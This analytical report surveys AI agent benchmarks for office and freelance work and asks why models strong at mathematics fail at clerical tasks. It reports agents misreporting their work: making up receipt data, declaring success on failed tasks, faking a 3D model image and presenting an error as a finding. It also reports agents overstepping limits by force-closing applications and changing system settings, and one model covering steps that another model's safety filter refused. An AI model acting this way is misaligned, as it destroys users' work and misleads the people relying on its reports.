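| Extracted data that the application keeps out of view | 16 of 108 | 14 of 108 |
| Bypassed the visible interface in some way | 27 of 108 | 45 of 108 |
| Changed system settings (part of the row above) | 6 of 108 | 35 of 108 |
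| Forced an application to close (part of the same row) | 11 of 108 | 12 of 108 |

These are counts of risky methods, and many of the runs may have done no harm. Reading a web page's stored data can be a sensible shortcut on a test machine, but forcing a program to close on an employee's computer can destroy unsaved work. One agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice, an office suite, and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

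### Scores from June to December 2026

Completion rates have risen considerably since June, but the published figures don't all measure the same thing. A release in August changed the tasks and their grading. Google and OpenAI both used only the part of that release that works offline, and both reported partial scores. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, records these differences. It ranks systems by partial score because partial scores distinguish them better, whereas Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full.

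The first four rows below come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, the benchmark's research and data partner, and the rest come from Steel.dev.

| Agent | Who ran or reported it | Tasks | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | Not stated | Release not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Not stated | Release not stated | 39.3% | 69.6% |
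| Claude Opus 5, second entry | Snorkel AI | Release not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | Release not stated | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August release, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August release | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August release, offline part | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August release, offline part, best of three runs | – | 69.2% |

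Both Opus 5 entries used maximum reasoning effort, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the 13-point difference in binary completion. The higher entry probably leaves out some tasks, because its score of 44.33% matches 43 completed tasks out of 97 but no whole number of tasks out of the full 108. Counting the other 11 as failures would reduce the score to 40%.

On any of these readings, the best agents finish well over June's 20.6% of workflows, but less than half. The leaderboard has no entry yet for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the best current result may be higher. Several other office benchmarks on Snorkel's site have lower top scores, such as 30.5% for insurance underwriting and 25.1% for financial workflows.

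### Work that is long because it repeats

OSWorld 2.0 excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat the same steps. A lot of clerical work is like that, including entering a stack of receipts or marking a class's exam papers. *OS-Marathon* (Wu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks of this kind. Each has an initial setup, a series of similar items to process and a closing step, such as emailing the finished form. People need roughly 50 to 200 steps to complete one.

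Five evaluators who hadn't helped to prepare the tasks did them under the same conditions as the agents. This supplies the human comparison that most office benchmarks lack. The figures show how often all the fields for one item, such as a receipt, were correct:

| Applications the task involves | People | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 82.6% | 69.0% |
| Three | 79.9% | 34.7% |
| Four | 76.5% | 31.6% |
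| All tasks | 80.5% | 51.4% |

People got about one item in five wrong, so perfection isn't a realistic standard for this work. The agent scored 14 points lower than people when the work involved only two applications. With three, its score halved while the human score hardly changed. Repetition by itself therefore seems less of a problem than combining information from several places for every item, such as the policy and supporting documents for an insurance claim.

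GPT-5.4 was the best agent that Wu and colleagues tested, but it is several models behind the current ones. When working on expense reports, one weaker agent clicked a prominent "Upload Receipt" button before it had opened any receipt, then made up a plausible date and amount. Others processed several items correctly but stopped before finishing the rest.

Errors also spread from one item to the next. An amount entered in the wrong field can displace a later entry, and it makes the summary total wrong even if the agent handles every other receipt correctly.

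### Chains of short tasks

Another way to make work longer is to join tasks that agents can already do. *ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combined tasks from the original OSWorld into 347 chains of two, three or four. A program rejected combinations in which one task would destroy something a later one needed, and a language model then rejected chains that couldn't plausibly belong to one person's session.

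Each agent attempted the chains in two ways, receiving either all the instructions at once or each new task after finishing the previous one. Both ways allowed the same total number of steps.

| Model | Whole chains, all at once | Whole chains, one at a time | Individual tasks, all at once | Individual tasks, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 31% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
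| Kimi 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 2% | 18% | 23% |

A chain is harder than a single task because every part has to succeed, but the last two columns show that agents also did worse at the parts themselves. Leading models of that generation completed around 80% of OSWorld tasks individually, while GPT-5.5 completed only 49% when it received the instructions together. The comparison isn't exact, because the chains use only about half of the original tasks.

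Siu and colleagues classified 320 failed runs. In 60% of them, the agent produced roughly the right file or output but with a wrong value or format. Giving agents the tasks one at a time reduced these near misses from 72% of failures to 47%. But the share of failures in which agents left several tasks partly done rose from 7% to 22%, and the share in which they took at most one action on a later task before declaring it finished rose from 1% to 15%.

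Agents score better when they receive tasks one at a time partly because of how the work is graded. The grader checks each task as soon as the agent finishes it, so damaging that work later doesn't lower the score. When the agent receives all the instructions at once, the grader checks everything at the end. The results come from one run per chain, and completion rates didn't fall steadily as chains got longer. With all the instructions given at once, GPT-5.5 completed 24% of two-task chains, 4% of three-task chains and 13% of four-task chains.

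### Business workflows without a screen

Much office automation doesn't involve a mouse or a screen. Zapier, for instance, connects web applications so that a new sale can trigger an email. *AutomationBench*, by Zapier employees Shepard and Salimans (2026), tests whether agents can run such workflows by sending requests to an application's API, the interface through which other programs use it. The benchmark has 600 public tasks and more than 600 private ones, and only the private tasks determine the official scores. The tasks cover sales, marketing, operations, support, finance and human resources, and use simulated versions of 47 applications.

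Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an example. The agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and notify the right team. The customer database lists three companies with similar names. A spreadsheet holds an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the €120,000 deal is worth

120,000 × 1.30 = $156,000.

Another spreadsheet has an old and a new classification of the customer, and the rule for choosing the team is in an email. If the parent company's account has a serious support case, a second team must also receive the notice.

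An agent passes the task only if the grader confirms that the right record changed, both notices contain the correct details, and three other teams received nothing. Checking those three teams stops an agent from passing by writing to everybody.

In April 2026 the best score was 9.9%, for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus declared success in 72% of the tasks it failed, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 91%. For unsupervised use, this is more worrying than the low score, because someone relying on the agents' own reports would have missed most of the failures.

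The low scores come from tasks made deliberately difficult, so they don't show that agents fail at ordinary automation. Shepard and Salimans started from workflows that Zapier customers had complained about, used language models to turn them into tasks, and made the easy ones harder by adding irrelevant records, misleading names and overriding rules. They kept the techniques that gave current models trouble. Even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97% on a separate set of simple workflows with explicit instructions, but it completed only 1.5% of the main benchmark. That gap is the clearest evidence in any of these tests of how much difficulty comes from finding and sorting out information.

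Scores have since risen sharply. In version 1.0.6, Zapier lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon as the top scorer in marketing (68%), operations (68%), finance (65%) and sales (59%). The best scores in support and human resources are 46% and 43%. Each figure is the best result from any model at any effort setting, so one agent with fixed settings would do somewhat worse overall.

According to the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1's score of 31.4% includes help from Opus 5, which stepped in whenever Fable 5.1's safety filter refused a step. This happened in about 40% of tasks, so the 14-point gain over Fable 5's 17.4% can't be credited to improvements in Fable alone.

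Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* gives higher scores because it awards partial credit for the share of each task's objectives that the agent completes without breaking a rule. That explains much of the gap between its 69% for GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's 41.4%, which counts only whole tasks. Gemini 4 Neon completes 94% of objectives but scores 79.3% after rule violations are counted, so it loses more points by breaking rules than by leaving objectives unfinished.

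### Whether a better harness helps

Changes to the harness have both raised and lowered these scores. Allowing Opus 4.7 to take several actions per step on OSWorld 2.0 raised binary completion from 13.9% to 18.2%, though its partial score stayed the same. On AutomationBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.6% when it had to search through all the API descriptions. Its score rose to 12.8% with simpler descriptions written by Zapier, and to 14.3% when it received only the tools the task needed. These gains are useful, but the agents still left most of the work unfinished.

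Simular, which helped create OSWorld 2.0, reports a larger saving. According to Steel.dev, Simular's Sai agent combines a neural network with explicit symbolic methods and reached a partial score of 73.0% at $15.70 per task, about a fifth of what an attempt with Opus 4.8 cost in June. Sai completed 28.3% of the tasks, so most of its partial score also came from tasks it didn't finish.

Splitting the work between agents made repetitive tasks worse. Wu and colleagues added an orchestrator, a program that gives each receipt or exam paper to a separate agent, and compared it with a single agent that had seen a person do part of the job. They ran this experiment with GPT-5, an older model:

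| Set-up | Items with every field correct |
|---|---|
| One agent | 25.3% |
| With an orchestrator | 16.0% |
| With a human demonstration | 41.2% |
| With both | 27.4% |

In one failed run, the first four agents entered their receipts correctly. The fifth deleted the uploaded receipts as incorrect, looked for them in the wrong folder and gave up. The sixth had no information about the deletion. It found a form that looked almost complete, uploaded its receipt again and reported success.

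The demonstration worked better because it showed the agent how to process an item. Recording even one item takes about 30 steps and nine million tokens, too much for the agent to keep in context, so the harness stored the steps as a linked set of short descriptions and screenshots and retrieved only those that matched the agent's next action. The agent could still ignore this guidance, and the demonstration didn't help once the agent had gone off course.

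### What the tests leave out

Each of these tests gives the agent a freshly prepared computer and a single job. The longest OSWorld 2.0 workflows should take a person about six hours, and ChainWorld gives the agent at most four tasks. No task depends on a decision the agent took part in months earlier or on work it left unfinished the week before.

The benchmarks also mostly leave out colleagues. AutomationBench doesn't let the agent ask questions, and the simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 can answer only from a fixed set of facts. A real colleague might notice that the agent has misunderstood the job, so leaving people out makes some tasks harder than they would be in an office. It makes others easier, because a colleague might also give the agent the wrong answer.

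Wu and colleagues point out that every organisation has its own expense form and every insurer its own claims portal. Their demonstration experiment suggests that agents gain a lot from seeing how a particular job works, so a score on unfamiliar tasks may underestimate an agent that has been shown how the work is done. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some professions are underrepresented because their work is hard to recreate and score. Complete professional workflows are seldom public, since they often involve sensitive data or software that only one company uses.

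## Would an employer or client accept what agents produce?

Somebody would still have to find and fix the faults in the expense claim that scored 0.76 out of 1. A reviewer who knows that 13 of 20 items are right, but not which 13, still has to check all 20.

An agent can also answer a question correctly but leave out something the client needs to know. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Owners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly told Anna that both dates qualify, but didn't mention that she stops qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale is delayed for long.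 Anna hadn't asked about a deadline, but a client expects an accountant to mention it.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round of the Epoch Automation Reports, Epoch AI's tests of agents on its own staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about the same context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

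In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders marked agents' work by hand against the points Epoch would use to assess an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Epoch would have rejected every output or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it.

The models may be meeting the easier requirements, so the 65% doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to doing these jobs. For instance, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. The leading companies' models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with this work.

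One of the tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Raising the budget would have been easy, but Astra didn't recognize the problem and treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the write-up could have mistaken the error for a real result.

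In a graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from, but it crammed so much information into one graph that readers would have struggled to get the point. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a clean and simple chart.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on its first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. This is the clearest case in these tests of an employer accepting an agent's work, though somebody still has to catch the unacceptable charts. Removing the task also makes the results look worse, since the average covers only the jobs that models still fail.

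In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre, so whether work is acceptable depends partly on whom the employer would otherwise hire. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that agents may not be reliable judges of their own work.

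Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability but 17 points apart on this test, so an employer couldn't have used the index to choose between them for this work. The test covers only a handful of tasks at one research organisation, which both sets the standard and grades the results.

### Freelance projects and the "reasonable client"

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses work done for far more clients. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done through the online marketplace Upwork. Each project includes the brief, the files needed for the work, and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took much longer, including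 a 60-hour job to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could satisfy the listed points and still fail professional standards, especially in design.

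When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. The projects it completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs. Agents did well at some audio editing, logo design, report writing and coding of interactive charts.

The judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliveries, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%. One delivery could have several of these faults. Some agents delivered an eight-second video to a client who wanted eight minutes, or drew a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. Many of these specialist projects failed because of faults that someone without specialist training could have caught in a routine check before delivery.

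The agents have improved since then. The table gives some of the rates on the leaderboard for Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's Cowork | 4.2% |
| Manus 1.0 | 2.5% |

*AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, puts Fable 5's success rate at 16.1%, which differs slightly from the Center for AI Safety's own figure. US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, so 16.1% means 35 successes. Even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the rest.

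The rise is partly due to changes in how the agents were run. In the latest round, a second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked the work against the brief and returned it for correction until it accepted the work or the money ran out. Agents also had 24 hours for each project, up from one hour in the first evaluations. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5, because its tokens cost more, and $50 for the other new entrants, up from $30 when the benchmark began.

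If Fable 5 spent its whole allowance every time, each accepted project would cost:

$150 ÷ 0.161 ≈ $930

That amount is an upper bound, but it is more than the $633 that a professional charged on average. It also leaves out the time a client would spend working out which projects to accept.

The Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges to decide whether a client would accept an agent's work. After calibration on older models, the judges ranked the new agents in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate nearly threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. Judging a delivery means opening it in professional software and examining it as a paying client would, which is also hard for agents. In one 3D project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of its model, which someone could have discovered only by opening the model and looking at its geometry.

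The human judgements have weaknesses as well. Judges in the original study spent an average of 11.4 minutes on work that had typically taken a professional more than a day. They agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers rechecked every delivery that had passed, so the low acceptance rate probably doesn't include many undeserved passes.

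### GDPval and comparison with experts

OpenAI's GDPval gives a much more favourable picture. It covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a price list, and a government service representative has to answer an enquiry about a retirement savings plan.

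Human experts compare an agent's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that by February 2026 the experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%. On this measure, agents had caught up with professionals.

Preferring one piece of work to another is different from accepting it, though. The better of two quotes may still contain a wrong price, and the worse one may be good enough to send. The win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. If an agent narrowly wins 74 of 100 comparisons but makes a serious mistake in each of the other 26, an employer might still prefer the person who lost most of them. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how the experts made their comparisons, including whether they judged as a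 paying customer would or went by superficial qualities.

Another problem is that developers can study the public tasks and train their models on similar ones. Hong and colleagues compare this to teaching a school pupil to pass a standardised exam. One way to look for the effect is to test models on new, private tasks of the same kind. Mercor, a company that builds tests and training material with professionals, wrote a set of these for GDPval. Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6% on the original and 65.3% on Mercor's version.

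The score fell by 13.3 points, so the shortfall from a perfect score grew by more than 60%, from 21.4 to 34.7 points. An employer who relied on the original score would have expected far fewer failures than the held-out tasks produced.

Training to the test could have caused the drop in at least two ways. A model may have seen the public tasks or discussions of their answers. Or its developer may have trained it on thousands of tasks that share GDPval's layout, types of attached files and standards for a good answer. The model would then have learned real skills, but ones that suit GDPval better than office work.

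The new tasks may also be harder, or the graders stricter. Running models released before GDPval on both versions would help test this. Those models can't have been trained on it, so if they dropped by 13 points as well, the difficulty of the new tasks would explain the result. If only newer models dropped, training to the test would be the better explanation. Professionals could also do both sets of tasks under the same conditions.

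Whatever the cause, 65.3% is the better guide for an employer, whose own tasks are also new to the model.

### How the choice of jobs affects the result

Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional computer work in OpenAI's September table, also aims to cover a broad range of occupations. Claude Fable 5 scored lowest of the four models with results on that test. It ranks first on the Remote Labor Index, but the July leaderboard had no rates for the other three. An employer can't tell from a single average over many occupations which of its own jobs an agent could take over.

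In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose their fields badly, because they select them by share of economic output or from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. In their view, many jobs already don't justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2, so the 206 tasks in their own benchmark, GDPx, cover only specialist fields.

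That is a sensible way to track the most advanced models, but it excludes much of the ordinary work this comparison is about. An employer deciding whether to automate its enquiries desk will learn more from a broad test, even if the work in it is cheap.

Mercor's APEX-Agents is another specialist test, with 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Unlike GDPval, it surrounds the necessary files with duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients. The table compares it with the other tests that describe how they judge the work:

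| Test | Who judges | Context the agent gets | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch, by hand, against its standard for staff | About what a new employee would get | Mostly specialist research, design and coding |
| Remote Labor Index | Three people, each acting as a reasonable client | The brief and the necessary files | Specialist, mostly visual and audio |
| GDPval | Experts who compare it with a professional's work | The request and the necessary files | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing |
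| APEX-Agents | A language model with a rubric | The necessary files among many irrelevant ones | Specialist finance, consulting and law |

The two tests with a standard for acceptance, Epoch's and the RLI, have the fewest passes. They also use very different work from GDPval, so the difference can't be explained by the stricter standard alone. Brand and Burnham point out that models are generally weaker at images, sound and video than at text. Agents were also limited by their software. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux desktop that Scale AI used for some agents, so they had to use a less capable program. For some other projects, agents had to generate video with Google's Veo 3, which garbles text on screen.

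### What the tests show about routine work

None of these tests consists mainly of clerical jobs. The GDPval quote and the savings-plan enquiry come closest, and GDPval is also where agents do best. But GDPval supplies the files that a clerk would have to ask for or track down, which removes much of the difficulty seen in the AutomationBench results.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier tried to automate a routine part of his job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes how he asked agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website. The task takes him about two hours and is mostly tedious, because tables have to go into Substack as screenshots and footnotes don't copy across.

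Claude, working through a browser extension, opened the File menu but reported that nothing had opened. It then copied the text one block at a time, and after a restart it began reading the article one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but left out some footnotes and made up the rest. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

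Ho also gave agents two harder jobs, rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model and writing an article from data. They failed at both, but he thought they would manage the website first, with an even chance of success by late 2027. He put the chance of an agent doing the publishing job on its first try by the end of 2026 at about 10%, and didn't expect an even chance until mid-2028.

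These agents are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would handle the same article. The comparison with chart-making is still useful, because Epoch staff do both jobs regularly and only chart-making has become partly automatic. A person can check a basic chart at a glance, whereas publishing an article involves many small steps on several sites, and a mistake can reach readers before anyone notices it. Both jobs are routine, so an employer can't tell from that alone which one an agent can do acceptably.

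The specialist tests show the same pattern. Agents do acceptable work on some freelance audio jobs that most office workers couldn't attempt, while other projects fail because of a missing file. Success seems to depend less on whether a person would consider the job difficult than on whether the request is complete and the agent can check its own work properly.

### Self-contained tasks and rising rates

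Even a high acceptance rate on these benchmarks might not carry over to a whole job. Brand and Burnham reviewed RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents, and argue that all three are too self-contained to measure full automation. The agent gets one fixed request, works alone and hands in one set of results, whereas employees ask what the request means, show a draft and revise it after comments. Employees also have to know the company's policies and goals, which the tasks leave out. Removing private information from the files may also simplify them.

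This criticism applies least to freelance work, because an outsider normally starts with little more than a brief. But Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring, project management and other jobs that involve dealing with the client or a team from their test, so an agent with a perfect score could still be worse than people at those jobs.

Brand and Burnham conclude that high scores would change jobs more than replace them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time planning, delegating and checking, much as programmers already do with coding agents. Ho similarly notes that models had mastered GDPval by early 2026 without much visible effect on the economy.

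These rates are rising very fast. The best RLI rate went from 2.5% to about 16% in under nine months. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on APEX-Agents, 30%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, although on a revised version of the test. If agents keep improving at anything like this speed, a low acceptance rate will be out of date within months, which makes it a weak basis for planning.

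Part of the increase comes from bigger budgets, better harnesses and revised tasks, as the RLI shows. Employers can also use bigger budgets and better harnesses, so those gains are real, but they shouldn't all count as progress in the models. Higher scores on self-contained tasks also don't address the complaint that such tasks leave out the rest of the job. Epoch's own tests address it better because the agents start with the context of a new employee. The best average on those tests rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, but agents still did none of the tasks to the standard for staff.

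Those two results are compatible, because acceptance can lag behind the average and then catch up quickly. Take a job with 20 requirements and suppose, for simplicity, that an agent meets each one independently with the same probability:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 82% | 2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the first two rows, the agent improves a lot but the employer sees almost no difference. Most of the benefit comes from the last few points. Real requirements aren't independent, and the last ones are often the hardest to meet, so the benefit may arrive more slowly than the table shows. Hong and colleagues still expect agents' work on more tasks to become acceptable, as it did for basic charts, and to have a much larger economic effect once it does.

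## Why can a system that proves theorems fail at an expense claim?

This puzzle predates the current models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models couldn't reliably handle "even relatively low-skill, computer-based work like remote executive assistance", although their capabilities were increasing very rapidly. Agents now do such work much better, but in OpenAI's September results, GPT-6 Astra still scored far higher on research mathematics than on long computer tasks.

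Some explanations concern how developers train models or what instructions leave out. Others involve how human abilities evolved, common sense, or learning from experience. The comparison itself may also be unfair. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they predict different patterns of failure, so test results can help distinguish between them.

### Training on answers that a program can check

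A language model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its own attempts turn out. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, one common version works like this:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
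3. The training software subtracts the average reward of the group from each solution's reward. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the solutions with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

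Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, and it only needs to succeed sometimes. But if all eight solutions fail, every value in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers repeat the process over many problems, which takes little effort when a program marks the solutions.

It is harder to train an agent on expense claims than on theorems. Each attempt needs its own inbox, bank account and portal, reset to the same starting point. If the only reward comes after several hundred actions, an agent that took 490 good steps and three bad ones gets the same low reward for all of them. Someone also has to decide what counts as a correct claim. People are too slow to mark every attempt, and if another model does the marking, the agent may learn to do whatever gets high marks instead of doing the job properly.

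If this explains the puzzle, models should have improved most where automatic checks exist, however hard the reasoning. Epoch AI found roughly this pattern when it looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress. Progress sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML V2, a test in which models work without external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

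### METR's judgement tasks

Tasks that require deep reasoning but can't be checked automatically are a better test of this explanation. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research and includes two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

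*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring arguments. If strength in mathematics came from a general ability to reason at length, it should have helped more with judging an argument.

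The same summary says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with none of the designs being useful, unless a design can be just acceptable without being one that METR would want to use. It does suggest that models can improve at work that a program can't grade. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, presumably in part because the scores depend on who gives them.

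Newsroom America reports a similar result from OpenAI, whose models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the lengths that models manage at an 80% success rate inside two AI companies. The extrapolated lengths are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. But METR's original tasks were both easier to do and easier to check, so these gaps can't show how much ease of checking matters on its own.

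Clerical work is often easy to check once somebody has built a simulated office and an answer key. A program graded the ExpenseFlow claim, and another grades every AutomationBench workflow. But developers have lacked a large supply of simulated offices and answer keys for training. If the training explanation is right, scores should jump as that supply grows. The best AutomationBench scores did rise more than fourfold after April, but companies don't publish enough about their training to show whether simulated offices caused the rise.

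### Checks that the agent can use while it works

Checks also help after training has finished. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. If a program can recognise a correct proof, the chance of having at least one after 50 attempts is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%.

Without the program, the agent has no good way to choose among its 50 candidate proofs, so its chance of submitting a correct one is still about 10%. Real attempts tend to share the same mistakes, which makes the gain smaller, but the program can still let an unreliable agent produce a proof that people can trust.

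An agent can't submit 50 versions of an expense claim and keep the one that the finance department approves. The portal may also accept a wrong account code without showing an error, so the agent doesn't know to correct it and the mistake stays in the claim.

Long mathematical projects show how much feedback on errors matters. Claude Fable 5.2 worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 30 hours, far longer than an expense claim should take, but a proof checker such as Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, so an agent can repair it before building on it.

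### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell is now a standard explanation for why some work is hard to automate. David Autor, one of the economists behind the 2003 definition of routine work, named the problem Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). His examples of skills that people can't put into rules included breaking an egg into a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor saw two ways round the problem: controlling the environment and letting the machine infer the rules from examples.

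Language models learn from examples well enough that the original paradox no longer explains much. Autor's list of tacit skills also included developing a hypothesis to explain something poorly understood. Mathematicians can't write down rules for finding new proofs either, but models now find proofs. If tacit skill were the only obstacle, theorems should have been as hard to automate as office work.

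A model can learn from public text how expense claims usually work, but not that one particular manager wants to see hotel bills before approving a trip. Only a few colleagues know things like this, so training on more public text won't teach a model about them.

This may help to answer a question Ho (2025) asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* Models at the time could do roughly hour-long tasks half the time, and most emails take less than an hour to write, so why did people still write their own? Someone who already knows what the recipient was promised last week can write an email quickly, but METR's measure of task length doesn't include the months that person spent learning this kind of context.

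As expected, agents do much better when they receive the missing facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed nearly all of Zapier's simple, explicit workflows but almost none of the main AutomationBench tasks. In OS-Marathon, a human demonstration helped GPT-5 considerably.

But the AutomationBench facts are all written down. Scattering them still causes trouble, because the agent has to find them among outdated versions and decide which to believe.

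Giving agents context doesn't prevent every failure. Epoch AI gave its agents about as much context as a new employee gets, and Hong reports that none of the six models met Epoch AI's standard for staff. Some of the rejected freelance work in the Remote Labor Index didn't follow clear instructions, such as how long a video should be.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals over hundreds of millions of years, so these abilities feel effortless even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it seems hard because people aren't very good at it. A machine has no such evolutionary history,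 so the order of difficulty can be reversed.

This evolutionary explanation fits the contrast between proving theorems and doing what a toddler can do better than it fits spreadsheet work. People did not evolve to reconcile invoices, and most find it tedious and make mistakes. But using office software does draw on some abilities that evolved long ago. A person can click on a moving advertisement or see that a video cut looks wrong without thinking about it, and agents struggled with both in OSWorld 2.0.

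Trouble with seeing the screen and clicking isn't the main reason agents fail. It explains some failures in visual work, but not errors such as using the wrong exchange rate. The leading agents complete about 90% of the short tasks in OSWorld-Verified, which require plenty of looking and clicking. In AutomationBench, agents work through APIs instead of a screen, and they still failed most of the tasks when the benchmark came out.

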